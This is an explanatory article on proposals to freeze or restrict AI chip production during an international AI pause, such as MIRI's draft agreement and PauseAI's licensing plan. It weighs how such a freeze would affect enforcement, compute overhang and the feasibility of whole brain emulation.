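# Freezing chip progress during an AI pause, and whether brain emulation could still be built

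## How a chip freeze and brain emulation come into conflict

An AI pause is a proposed halt, or a long slowdown, in the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Its supporters fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every kind of mental work, before anyone solves the alignment problem, which is how to make such a system act on human values. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement between states that might hold for decades while work on the problem continues. The delay in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* is shorter. The American and Chinese governments step in, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project believes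 people can slow superintelligence down but cannot prevent it.

Developers train advanced AI on large numbers of specialised computer chips, so governments could enforce a pause by controlling who uses those chips and for what. Some plans would also stop chips from getting better. Some supporters of a pause hope that scientists will use the time to develop whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into a computer. Emulation also needs a great deal of computing power, which its advocates have generally expected better chips to supply. People who want both a chip freeze and emulation may therefore have conflicting goals.

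### What a brain emulation is

A whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's behaviour. An emulation of a person's brain should have that person's memories and way of reasoning. "Mind uploading" is an older name for copying a person this way.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of two decades of neuroscience, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation need only match a system's outputs, while an emulation also produces them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. A chatbot trained on a novelist's letters might imitate her well enough to fool a reader, but it would still be only a simulation, because an emulation would have to contain counterparts of her neurons, connected as hers were.

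Their minimum standard requires a model to cover nearly all the neurons and follow an accurate map of the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The model must also distinguish cell types and work at the timescale on which neurons fire. They define a "whole" brain as at least 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the volume. The standard does not require the model to form new memories, so a model could meet it and still fall well short of a working person.

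Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work of building an emulation into three tasks: recording a brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring, and modelling the two together.

**Scanning the brain.** Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses. Complete maps exist for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000. A human brain has about 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of an entire human brain would take up 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, enough to fill more than a billion one-terabyte laptop drives.

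**Learning how its neurons compute.** A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one must stimulate another to make it fire, or how a connection changes with use. To find those rules, researchers record activity in living brains. They have not yet recorded every individual neuron in any animal's brain. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and roughly half of the roundworm's neurons. Most such recordings take between one and thirty readings a second, too few to follow individual firings, and last minutes or hours. The slower changes that underlie learning are even harder to observe. A model without them might briefly respond as the original brain would, but never learn anything.

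To run a brain emulation, a computer has to hold the state of every neuron and synapse in memory and update it many times for each simulated second. No single chip can hold a human brain, so thousands of chips must constantly exchange signals. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips as the main bottlenecks, ahead of arithmetic speed.

A chip freeze most directly affects running the model, although tracing neurons through a zettabyte of images also takes computing. The field that would have to finish all this work is tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

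### The units of computing

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as a single addition. Adding up a supermarket receipt of thirty items takes 29 FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures the rate of work, so a shopper who adds one price every two seconds works at half a FLOP/s. The difference matters for the law because a training cap limits the total FLOP that developers may use to train one AI model, however fast their machines are.

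The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia sells for AI work. It performs about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that suits AI. A person doing one operation every two seconds would need about 63 million years to do what the H100 does in one second. Data centres contain different kinds of chips, so analysts convert their computing power into H100-equivalents. For example, 200 chips that are each half as fast as an H100 count as 100 H100-equivalents.

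Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make them. A chip factory is called a fab, and one fab can make chips for many designers. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The industry names nodes by a length, such as 28 or 5 nanometres, though these lengths no longer match any particular part of the chip. Newer nodes have smaller numbers, fit more transistors into the same area and use less energy per operation. The main processor in a recent phone usually comes from a node of 5 nanometres or below, while the controller in a washing machine can come from a much older one.

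Price-performance is the computing speed, in FLOP/s, that a dollar of hardware buys. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, or roughly 32 billion FLOP/s per dollar. That figure doubles if the chip's price halves, or if Nvidia releases a chip twice as fast at the same price.

### Why emulation appears in plans for a pause

Supporters of a pause have to say how the extra time should be used. One option is for current alignment researchers to continue their work, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, think those researchers are not capable enough to succeed. According to MIRI's strategy update (2024), both men believe that humanity should not attempt alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They want people to become more intelligent first, with uploading as one possible method,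 and to leave alignment to those smarter people.

Soares has gone further and proposed that researchers stop pursuing de novo AGI (artificial general intelligence designed or trained from scratch) and work on emulation or on enhancing human intelligence instead. Part of his reasoning is that a government that has halted AI must one day decide whether it is safe to start again, and officials may have no good way of telling. MIRI suggests that emulation has far lower risks and much clearer criteria for success. That seems right as far as it goes, since friends and colleagues could at least compare a copied person with the one they knew, while a new kind of mind has no original to compare it with.

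A faithful copy of a decent person should also have that person's values from the start, without anyone having to work out how to instil them in a machine. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, discusses emulation as one of several ways to obtain what he calls enhanced human labour, and he has since suggested that such techniques might provide human-like values by default along with better-than-human research ability. Because an emulation would be software, its operators could copy it and could run it faster than a human thinks, though its speed would depend heavily on the hardware.

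Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on emulation alone. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concentrates on biological enhancement, including genetic engineering. They call enhancement the most promising of many possible uses of a shutdown, but say it is "very uncertain" whether it would work. They are more certain that AI companies have to stop first, because enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment. In a companion page, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they describe any attempt to have people keep up with advancing AI as doomed. On this view, a pause makes enhancement worth attempting because it gives enhanced researchers time to solve alignment, which would allow the pause to end well.

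*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, by the LessWrong writer djbinder, argues that money spent on emulation now is probably poor value. The benefit depends on emulations greatly reducing the danger from AI and on a worldwide moratorium lasting long enough for the technology to mature, and both seem unlikely to djbinder. Without a moratorium, djbinder expects AGI to arrive first and to do almost any mental work for far less money than an emulated person could. This is a serious objection if emulation has to race against AI, but it has much less force during a pause like the one Yudkowsky and Soares ask for. Even then, it remains doubtful whether the pause would hold and whether emulated people would be as useful as their advocates hope.

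### The conflict as a chain of premises

The argument that a chip freeze and emulation conflict runs as follows.

1. A training cap gets weaker as computing gets cheaper. When a forbidden training run needs a vast and costly data centre, inspectors have something conspicuous to look for. As price-performance rises, the same run needs fewer chips and less money, and more people can afford to carry it out in secret.
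2. Some plans for a long pause therefore stop chips from improving. They may do so through a technology freeze, which lets fabs go on making existing kinds of chip but bans better manufacturing processes and more efficient designs. A production halt is stricter and stops the making of new AI chips altogether.
3. Estimates of when emulation will become possible often assume that chips keep improving.
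4. A plan that includes a chip freeze and relies on emulation to bring the pause to an end may therefore block its own exit.

The first premise is largely arithmetic. Suppose price-performance doubles every two years. After ten years a given sum buys 32 times as much computing, and a run that would have taken two years on a $500,000 cluster takes about three weeks on a new one at the same price. The worry is also an old one. *Superintelligence 27*, notes for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, warned that better hardware would make it harder to limit how much computing an AI could reach, and would give a better chance to small projects, which may care less about safety. People can reasonably dispute how much of the problem lies with chips. Developers also find better training methods, which yield more capable AI from the same number of FLOP,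 and a hardware freeze does not address this. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their proposed limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

Designers of pause policies disagree about whether a pause needs a chip freeze. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project treats growth in ordinary consumer computing as a risk but suggests remedies milder than a freeze. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double, governments might introduce tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

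The link between emulation and better chips is more open to dispute. LessWrong's reference entry *Whole Brain Emulation* reports that advocates expect emulation to follow inevitably from trends such as Moore's law, the tendency of chips to hold more transistors over time. It also mentions a view that emulation needs no innovations beyond much faster processors and finer scanning. If that view is right, a chip freeze blocks one of the two advances emulation needs. But the view leaves out the need to learn the rules by which neurons compute, which may turn out to be the slowest part of the work. In that case, a chip freeze could last many years without delaying emulation. The effect of a freeze also depends on how finely the model has to represent the brain, which nobody yet knows. Zanichelli and colleagues give a requirement of about 10 billion billion FLOP/s for a human-scale model, but a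 finer model could need far more. A government under a technology freeze could also buy more of the old chips, at greater expense and with a larger electricity bill.

Even if all this is right, a chip freeze may only delay emulation rather than block it. djbinder points out that if the pause is stable, emulation still arrives eventually and the delay does little harm. The delay matters if the pause is likely to collapse before then. A freeze would also slow work on de novo AGI, so its effect depends on which of the two it slows more. A government that planned to end the pause through biological enhancement would have much less reason to worry about a chip freeze.

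## What pause proposals would do to chip making

Proposals for an AI pause differ in how they treat the factories that make AI chips. Some would only have inspectors track the chips. Others would limit how many chips a factory makes, stop engineers from improving them, or close the factories. The policies fall into five groups, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Policy | May fabs make new AI chips? | May the chips improve? | What happens to existing AI chips? |
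|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored production | Yes, and inspectors track them | Yes | Owners keep them, under inspection |
| Ceiling on yearly output | Yes, up to a quota | Yes | Owners keep them, under inspection |
| Technology freeze | Yes, but only current kinds | No | Owners keep them, under inspection |
| Production halt | No | No | Owners keep them until they wear out |
| Removal | No, and the fabs close | No | Governments collect or destroy them |

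A plan can combine several of these measures. The most detailed draft agreement, by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, includes monitoring, an optional ceiling and a technology freeze, but it would let fabs keep operating.

### Tracking chips without limiting them

The mildest plans regulate AI training and leave chip making almost alone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, written in 2023 by the policy campaigner Andrea Miotti and a co-author, is a draft treaty of this kind. Its members would ban AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and would regulate those that take more than 10²¹. They would also report the size and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware and allow others to verify the reports. No article limits how many chips a company may make or how fast the chips may become. Because Miotti and his co-author expected dangerous AI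 to need less computing as methods improved, members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit.

PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes a treaty that would allow general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if their safety can be guaranteed. The group lists inspections of chip factories among the ways to check compliance.

A companion page, PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, explains why chip making is a good place to apply pressure. The most advanced AI chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, at about $200 million each, using mirrors from the German company Zeiss. TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of modern AI chips. Three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.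 ASML's machines also have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan.

PauseAI asks governments to control finished chips rather than use those switches. Manufacturers would install firmware, the basic software built into a device, that stops a chip after a set amount of work unless its owner holds a licence. A public authority would issue the licences and keep the cryptographic keys. Governments would find existing chips and have their owners install the new firmware. Under this plan, fabs could stay open and chips could keep improving, because licensing can limit fast chips as well as slow ones.

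That depends on whether the firmware can resist people trying to defeat it. PauseAI thinks a version could be ready within a year. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, think two to five years is more realistic for mechanisms that could withstand a capable state cheating in secret. They also point out that someone with hidden chips could decline to update them. If they are right, a plan that relies on licences needs some other protection in its early years.

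### Ceilings on yearly output

A ceiling limits how fast the world's stock of AI chips can grow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out how one might work. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, and the paper goes further than the group's web page.

Governments would first agree on which chips count as high-performance, based on computing density, memory speed or results on standard tests. Chip-producing countries would then divide a world quota among their manufacturers, and a company would need a licence to produce more than a set amount. Manufacturers would log each batch of silicon wafers in a tamper-proof record, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping data. A company that exceeded its quota could face fines, lose its licence or lose access to lithography machines and design software.

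Al Ramiah and colleagues want the quota to slow the growth of computing and give regulators time to build other safeguards. Governments could raise or lower the quota as their view of the risk changed. One model for the proposal is the United States Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs according to expected legitimate use. Another is OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that coordinates how much its members pump.

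One weakness of the comparison with drugs is that chips improve over time, while a gram of morphine stays the same. If a new chip is twice as fast as the old one, a quota of a million chips adds twice as much computing. Regulators could avoid this by setting the quota in FLOP/s, or by freezing the technology as well. Al Ramiah and colleagues seem to expect the technology to keep advancing, since they want regulators to update the list of controlled equipment regularly. A quota of this kind would make computing scarcer than it would otherwise be, but would not stop chips from improving.

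In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found that only two included caps on chip production. Those two were the MIRI draft and a paper Koopmanschap co-wrote with Al Ramiah and others.

### The hardware articles of the MIRI agreement

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has fifteen articles, which a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce. The two countries would form an Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would run inspections and keep the technical rules up to date, but either country could veto its decisions.

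The hardware rules are meant to make a training cap enforceable. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as in the 2023 treaty, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Article II defines "advanced computer chips" as those made at the 28-nanometre node or newer. "AI chips" are the subset designed mainly for AI, and may include other chips that can be effectively repurposed for it. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. At realistic efficiency, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

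**Article V** deals with chips that already exist. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. It would then give the Technical Body a register of the chips, updated at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

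**Article VI** covers new chips. Inspectors would track them from the manufacture of the processor and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation in a declared facility. A fab where tracking was not possible would have to stop making AI chips until the Technical Body was satisfied. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, condenses this to a rule that chip facilities accept monitoring "or else shut down", but under the full text, production could resume once monitoring worked.

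Under the article, members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but selling chip-making equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. Scher and colleagues propose the stricter rule for equipment because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a fab can supply new ones for many more. A country might otherwise join the agreement, build up its chip industry with the other members' help and then leave.

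Paragraph 7 addresses the same worry by letting the Executive Council limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limit is meant to lengthen breakout time, the time a state would need to build prohibited AI after leaving the agreement. A state with millions of spare chips could do this quickly, so the council would allow enough production to replace ageing chips, with modest growth for approved uses, but not enough for anyone to stockpile chips. The draft gives no figure and does not require the council to set a limit.

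**Article VII** controls how chips are used. It provides for inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use to check that no one is doing forbidden training. If the Technical Body could not verify this, the chips would have to be switched off. The Body could also limit the chips' calculation speed, their memory bandwidth or the speed of the links between them. With slow links, for instance, chips could still run an existing AI model, but training a new one would be very hard. Such limits could hinder brain emulation even on legal hardware, because emulation depends heavily on memory and fast links.

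Article VIII contains the technology freeze. It restricts four kinds of research, two of them about hardware: advances in making "AI-relevant chips or chip components", and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. A division of the Technical Body would classify each restricted activity as "controlled" or "banned". Researchers could continue controlled work under supervision, but countries would have to prohibit banned work and could not fund it, teach it, publish it or supply tools for it.

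The text therefore leaves some room for chip research to continue under supervision. The notes to the article are stricter and describe the design of more efficient AI chips as banned. According to the notes, such chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. Inspectors can track AI chips largely because the chips are so hard to make that only a few places produce them, so new manufacturing methods are a danger. The Technical Body could change these categories later, but Washington or Beijing could veto the change. Article VIII also allows restrictions on other routes to AI, and its notes mention connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, as a possible example.

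Enforcing the freeze would require monitoring an industry much larger than AI research. In their notes to Article IX, Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while the relevant hardware companies employ around a million people. They suggest monitoring the companies instead of individual engineers. A small group of rogue engineers would struggle to build a fab, since chip makers depend on many specialised suppliers.

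A country could leave the agreement under Article XV after giving twelve months' notice. MIRI explains that the other members could use that year to make sure the departing country did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and that the country would have to cooperate. Presumably, it might have to give up chips or chip-making equipment.

### How much of computing a freeze would reach

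The MIRI draft targets AI chips and is meant to leave everything else alone. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly suggests that states could monitor all the relevant facilities and prevent new ones with minimal impact on consumer hardware.

Monitoring could plausibly treat AI chips separately from other chips. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors can easily tell a current AI chip from a phone chip, because the AI chip has much more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers. But they acknowledge that some of the same manufacturing processes produce both. A company could use a better process developed for phone chips to make AI chips too. A strict ban on advances in making AI-relevant chips would therefore also hold back phone processors,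 and probably much of the most advanced chip making.

The distinction between AI chips and high-end consumer chips is also blurry. MIRI estimates that an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. They would consider restricting research into consumer hardware if that hardware became efficient enough at training AI to make cheating hard to detect.

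Between 2009 and 2012, the computer scientist Anthony Berglas argued for a moratorium on faster computers in general, because the more narrowly a government defines the technology it wants to stop, the harder that technology is to stop while everything around it advances. A general moratorium would avoid arguments about which chips count as AI chips, but it would also freeze the hardware used in medicine, science and ordinary business. Berglas has reportedly changed his mind since.

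*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay that cites Berglas, considers whether governments could slow chip progress, without arguing that they should. It describes two ways to do so. If all research ended, manufacturers could still cut costs somewhat on existing production lines, but prices would soon level off. If research continued but the fabs were gone, the new knowledge would have little practical use, because chips could be made only in small and very expensive batches. On this account, AI chips would still become somewhat cheaper for a while after a technology freeze.

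According to the essay, keeping the price of computing high would also hurt poorer countries in particular, and slower economic growth leads to more deaths.

Export controls offer some evidence about whether a freeze would hold. American and Dutch rules prevent the Chinese chip maker SMIC from buying ASML's EUV machines. This slowed SMIC but did not stop it, since PauseAI cites a 2024 report that SMIC could produce 5-nanometre chips with older equipment, although many of the chips were faulty. However, SMIC had strong government backing and was free to do its own research. The MIRI draft would constrain SMIC much more tightly, provided China kept to the agreement, because it would restrict SMIC's research and make China one of the two governments enforcing the freeze.

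### Halting production and removing the chips

Scher and colleagues discuss stricter measures and explain why they did not choose them. If inspectors could not monitor production or prevent smuggling, countries could ban all new AI chips, which would leave fewer chips to divert. Inspectors would still have to visit the fabs to confirm that they had closed or were making only other kinds of chip. The world would also lose any benefits from permitted uses of new chips, such as running existing AI models.

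They also have a diplomatic reason not to halt production. Their draft lets countries that join keep making and using AI chips, while countries outside are largely cut off. A production halt would remove part of the incentive to join.

Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a halt as a last resort. They think tracking can keep new chips under control for now, and that if tracking failed, governments could stop production because so few companies make the chips, their memory and the machines needed to produce them. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and sets aside the legal, commercial and political obstacles, which would be very large for a halt.

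Some advocates of a pause would go beyond a halt and dismantle the whole supply chain. Governments would shut down the most advanced fabs and the companies that supply them, then get rid of the AI chips in data centres. They could compensate the companies and pay above the market price for chips handed in. They might also monitor the industry's former engineers to prevent anyone from starting again in secret.

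Supporters of removing powerful chips from circulation see it as an alternative to mass surveillance. If the chips remain and dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, governments may feel they have to monitor more and more of what people do with computers. Removing the chips would leave much less to monitor. Supporters think consumers would lose little apart from AI, even if the policy reversed a decade of progress in AI hardware, because phones and laptops have improved only slowly in recent years.

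This may underestimate the effect on products other than AI chips. TSMC's fabs also make phone processors, so closing them would interrupt the supply of new phones. Older fabs could take over some of the work, but the older the technology a ban covered, the more companies it would have to include. In 2012, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*, five manufacturers could make chips at 20 to 22 nanometres, compared with twenty at the much older 130-nanometre node.

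Governments would also have to find the existing chips. Supporters of removal are confident that most are in data centres, which use too much power to hide easily. Koopmanschap and Barten report less reassuring figures from the research group Epoch AI. It could trace 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them, and had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total. Its survey of facilities was limited to large sites and public information, so intelligence agencies with legal powers would do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

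The main advantage of removal is a long breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. The cost of a single fab makes this believable. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a projected TSMC plant at more than $26 billion, about what the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars. With chips and fabs still in place, a state could move much faster. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, and they do not think the extra breakout time clearly justifies shutting off all AI chips.

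Whether a pause freezes chip technology at today's level or removes advanced chip making would make a large difference to anyone hoping to build a brain emulation. Under the MIRI draft, a government would still have chips of today's quality and factories able to make more, subject to any yearly limit. If those chips and factories were removed, it would have to use older, weaker machines or rebuild an industry that other countries had agreed to keep closed.

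### What governments have adopted

No government appears to have adopted a ceiling on AI chip production, a technology freeze or a production halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and in July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described all eight sets of measures as proposals.

The measures in force are narrower than the pause proposals. American export controls limit the sale of AI chips and chip-making equipment to dozens of countries, and the Netherlands requires permits for exports of ASML's EUV machines. These rules restrict who can buy the technology, but they do not cap how many chips TSMC makes or how fast it improves them. US Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on new AI data centres, which could reduce demand for chips but would not restrict the fabs directly.

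MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its agreement all at once. In the path it describes, the United States and China would first pledge not to use AI for acts such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, while each started to track AI hardware and research at home. They would then set up secure lines of communication and notify each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate binding limits on training while testing ways to check each other's compliance.

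## Why pause designers want computing to stop getting cheaper

A chip freeze would be expensive and unpopular, and the main argument for it is a matter of arithmetic. A training cap gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and the cost of training depends on two quantities:

cost of reaching a forbidden capability = training FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per dollar

Training takes fewer FLOP as researchers find better methods (algorithmic progress), and each dollar buys more FLOP as chips improve. FLOP per dollar equals the hardware's price-performance multiplied by the number of seconds it runs and the share of its top speed it reaches in practice. If the FLOP needed fall by a factor of *a* each year and FLOP per dollar rise by a factor of *p*, the training cost after *t* years is the original cost divided by (*a* × *p*)ᵗ.

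### What $500,000 buys

The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s costing about $500,000, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Few people would attempt a secret training run that long. These times follow from Scher and colleagues' assumption that someone training in secret would use 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on an H100 as 16-bit arithmetic, and would reach half the chip's top speed. The doubling and halving cancel out, so the sixteen chips together do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second.

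In future, the same money will buy more computing, and training a model of a given capability will take less computing. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* finds that price-performance has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. For algorithmic progress, Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and co-authors that the FLOP needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. The table applies both rates to a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, and shows how long $500,000 of newly bought hardware would take to train it.

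| What improves | Today | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Chips only | 2 years | 100 days | 2 weeks |
| Training methods only | 2 years | 3 days | 18 minutes |
| Chips and training methods | 2 years | 10 hours | 20 seconds |

The ten-year figures that include better methods are extrapolations, and probably absurd ones. Nobody knows whether methods can keep improving threefold a year for a decade. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and co-authors estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. But methods would still improve faster than chips even if they improved only twofold a year. In five years, they would cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 32, while chips would improve about sevenfold.

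This is awkward for supporters of a chip freeze, because better chips are a smaller part of the problem than better methods. If methods kept improving threefold a year, freezing chips would only stretch the five years in the bottom row to just under seven. A freeze would help much more if governments also stopped research into better methods, because better chips would then be the only thing still shortening the forbidden run. After ten years, that run would take two years with a freeze and two weeks without one. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research into both chips and methods.

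Better methods would also undermine the legal limits. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers would no longer need anyone's approval. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors could compensate only by monitoring clusters a third as large each year. The monitoring threshold would fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and later to home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

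### How fast chips are improving

Epoch AI calculates price-performance by dividing the total computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. It estimates growth of 49 per cent a year, which doubles the computing that a dollar buys every 1.7 years. The estimate covers only three years, and the plausible range is 36 to 66 per cent a year, which would mean a 22-fold to 159-fold gain over a decade. Price-performance rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

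Studies of longer periods give similar rates. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025 and found that 16-bit speed per dollar rose by 41 per cent a year. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the costs of AI-generated content, finds that the price of a given 16-bit speed falls by 30 per cent a year, equivalent to 43 per cent more speed per dollar. Some earlier forecasts were lower. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) compared the H100 with its predecessor, the A100, and projected a 38-fold gain over fifteen years, or about 27 per cent a year. Chips have since improved faster than that.

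Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that a dollar spent on Nvidia's data-centre chips bought only 9 per cent more memory each year, and 8 per cent more memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor. These figures matter at least as much for brain emulation as the headline rate, because memory is one of emulation's main bottlenecks.

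It is not yet clear whether the shortage of memory chips in 2026 has interrupted the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives the 49 per cent figure, but the sales data behind it stop at the end of 2025. A shortage would have to be severe or long to matter much for a pause lasting decades. If it made AI chips 20 per cent more expensive, the usual rate of improvement would cancel the increase in less than six months.

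Energy efficiency has risen at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), computing per watt on the best AI chips has doubled every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a faster rate of 55 per cent a year for each year's most powerful Nvidia chip.

### Hiding a data centre

Efficient chips need less power, so they would help someone breaking the pause to hide a data centre, though how much they help depends on its size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

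At a site with 10,000 H100s, the chips draw about 7 megawatts, roughly as much as 7,000 American homes. If efficiency keeps rising by 40 per cent a year, chips with the same total computing power will need about 1.3 megawatts in five years and 0.24 megawatts in ten, which is what about 350 H100s use today. After ten years of progress, spies might therefore well miss a data centre that they could probably find today.

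The argument has limits because power use is only one clue. Inspectors would also have factory records, sales records, whistleblowers and the right to visit suspicious sites. A cheat would first have to obtain thousands of chips secretly, and more efficient chips would not make that easier if inspectors tracked every chip from the factory. A cluster of 16 H100s draws only about 11 kilowatts, so even today nobody could find it from its electricity use. A freeze on efficiency would help inspectors most in finding medium-sized sites whose owners already have the chips.

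### Progress stored up during a pause

A common argument against pausing AI is that hardware would keep improving in the meantime. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a 2023 debate over pausing AI, explains this idea of a "compute overhang". When a pause on training ends, companies rush to build AI on much better hardware, and AI advances in one large jump. Gradual progress seems safer, since developers can find and fix problems in fairly simple systems before they build more powerful ones.

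If computing kept getting cheaper at the current rate during a ten-year pause, a company with the same budget could buy 54 times as much of it by the end. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because companies have spent more. At that pace, a 54-fold increase takes about two and a half years, so when the pause ended, companies could make about two and a half years' worth of pre-pause growth all at once. Any improvements in training methods would add to the jump, and could easily add more than the chips did.

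One reply is to end the pause slowly. If governments raised the training cap over five years, they could absorb a 54-fold overhang by letting training runs grow 2.2-fold each year, less than half the recent pace. This would work only if governments kept to the schedule even as companies and rival states pressed them to go faster.

A pause could collapse at an unplanned time. In the same debate, Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the overhang or need increasingly severe international pressure to keep it going. People who accept his argument may conclude that nobody should start a long pause, but supporters of a freeze can also use it, because a freeze would leave much less hardware progress to release. If the pause then failed, companies would resume training on the kind of chips they had when it began.

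But they might have far more of those chips. Epoch AI finds that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. More computing power per dollar accounts for less than half of that growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest. A technology freeze would not limit that spending, so a plan to prevent an overhang would also need to cap chip production.

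One form of overhang can take effect during the pause itself. Some recent models give better answers when they use more computing on each question, which cheaper chips make affordable and a training cap does not limit. Scher and colleagues treat such models as an early sign that AI may come to depend less on the huge training runs that their agreement is designed to catch.

### Whether a freeze would hold prices still

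The price history of the H100 gives some idea of how much cheaper a chip gets when its design stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for one in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, a dollar spent on H100s bought 25 per cent more computing in 2025 than in 2023. The average for all AI chips rose by 150 per cent over the same period, so most of the gain came from new models, which a freeze would prevent. But Nvidia had little reason to cut prices while customers were competing for every chip it could supply, so prices might fall further if chips were less scarce.

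If governments paused AI by banning the largest training runs, companies would need fewer new chips, and Nvidia might have to accept a smaller profit on each one. Epoch AI estimates that Google already gets about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar from its TPU v6e as Nvidia's customers get from the GB300, partly because Google pays its suppliers' prices while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit. Chip prices might therefore fall by half or more without any improvement in technology, but only once, because they cannot stay below the cost of production for long.

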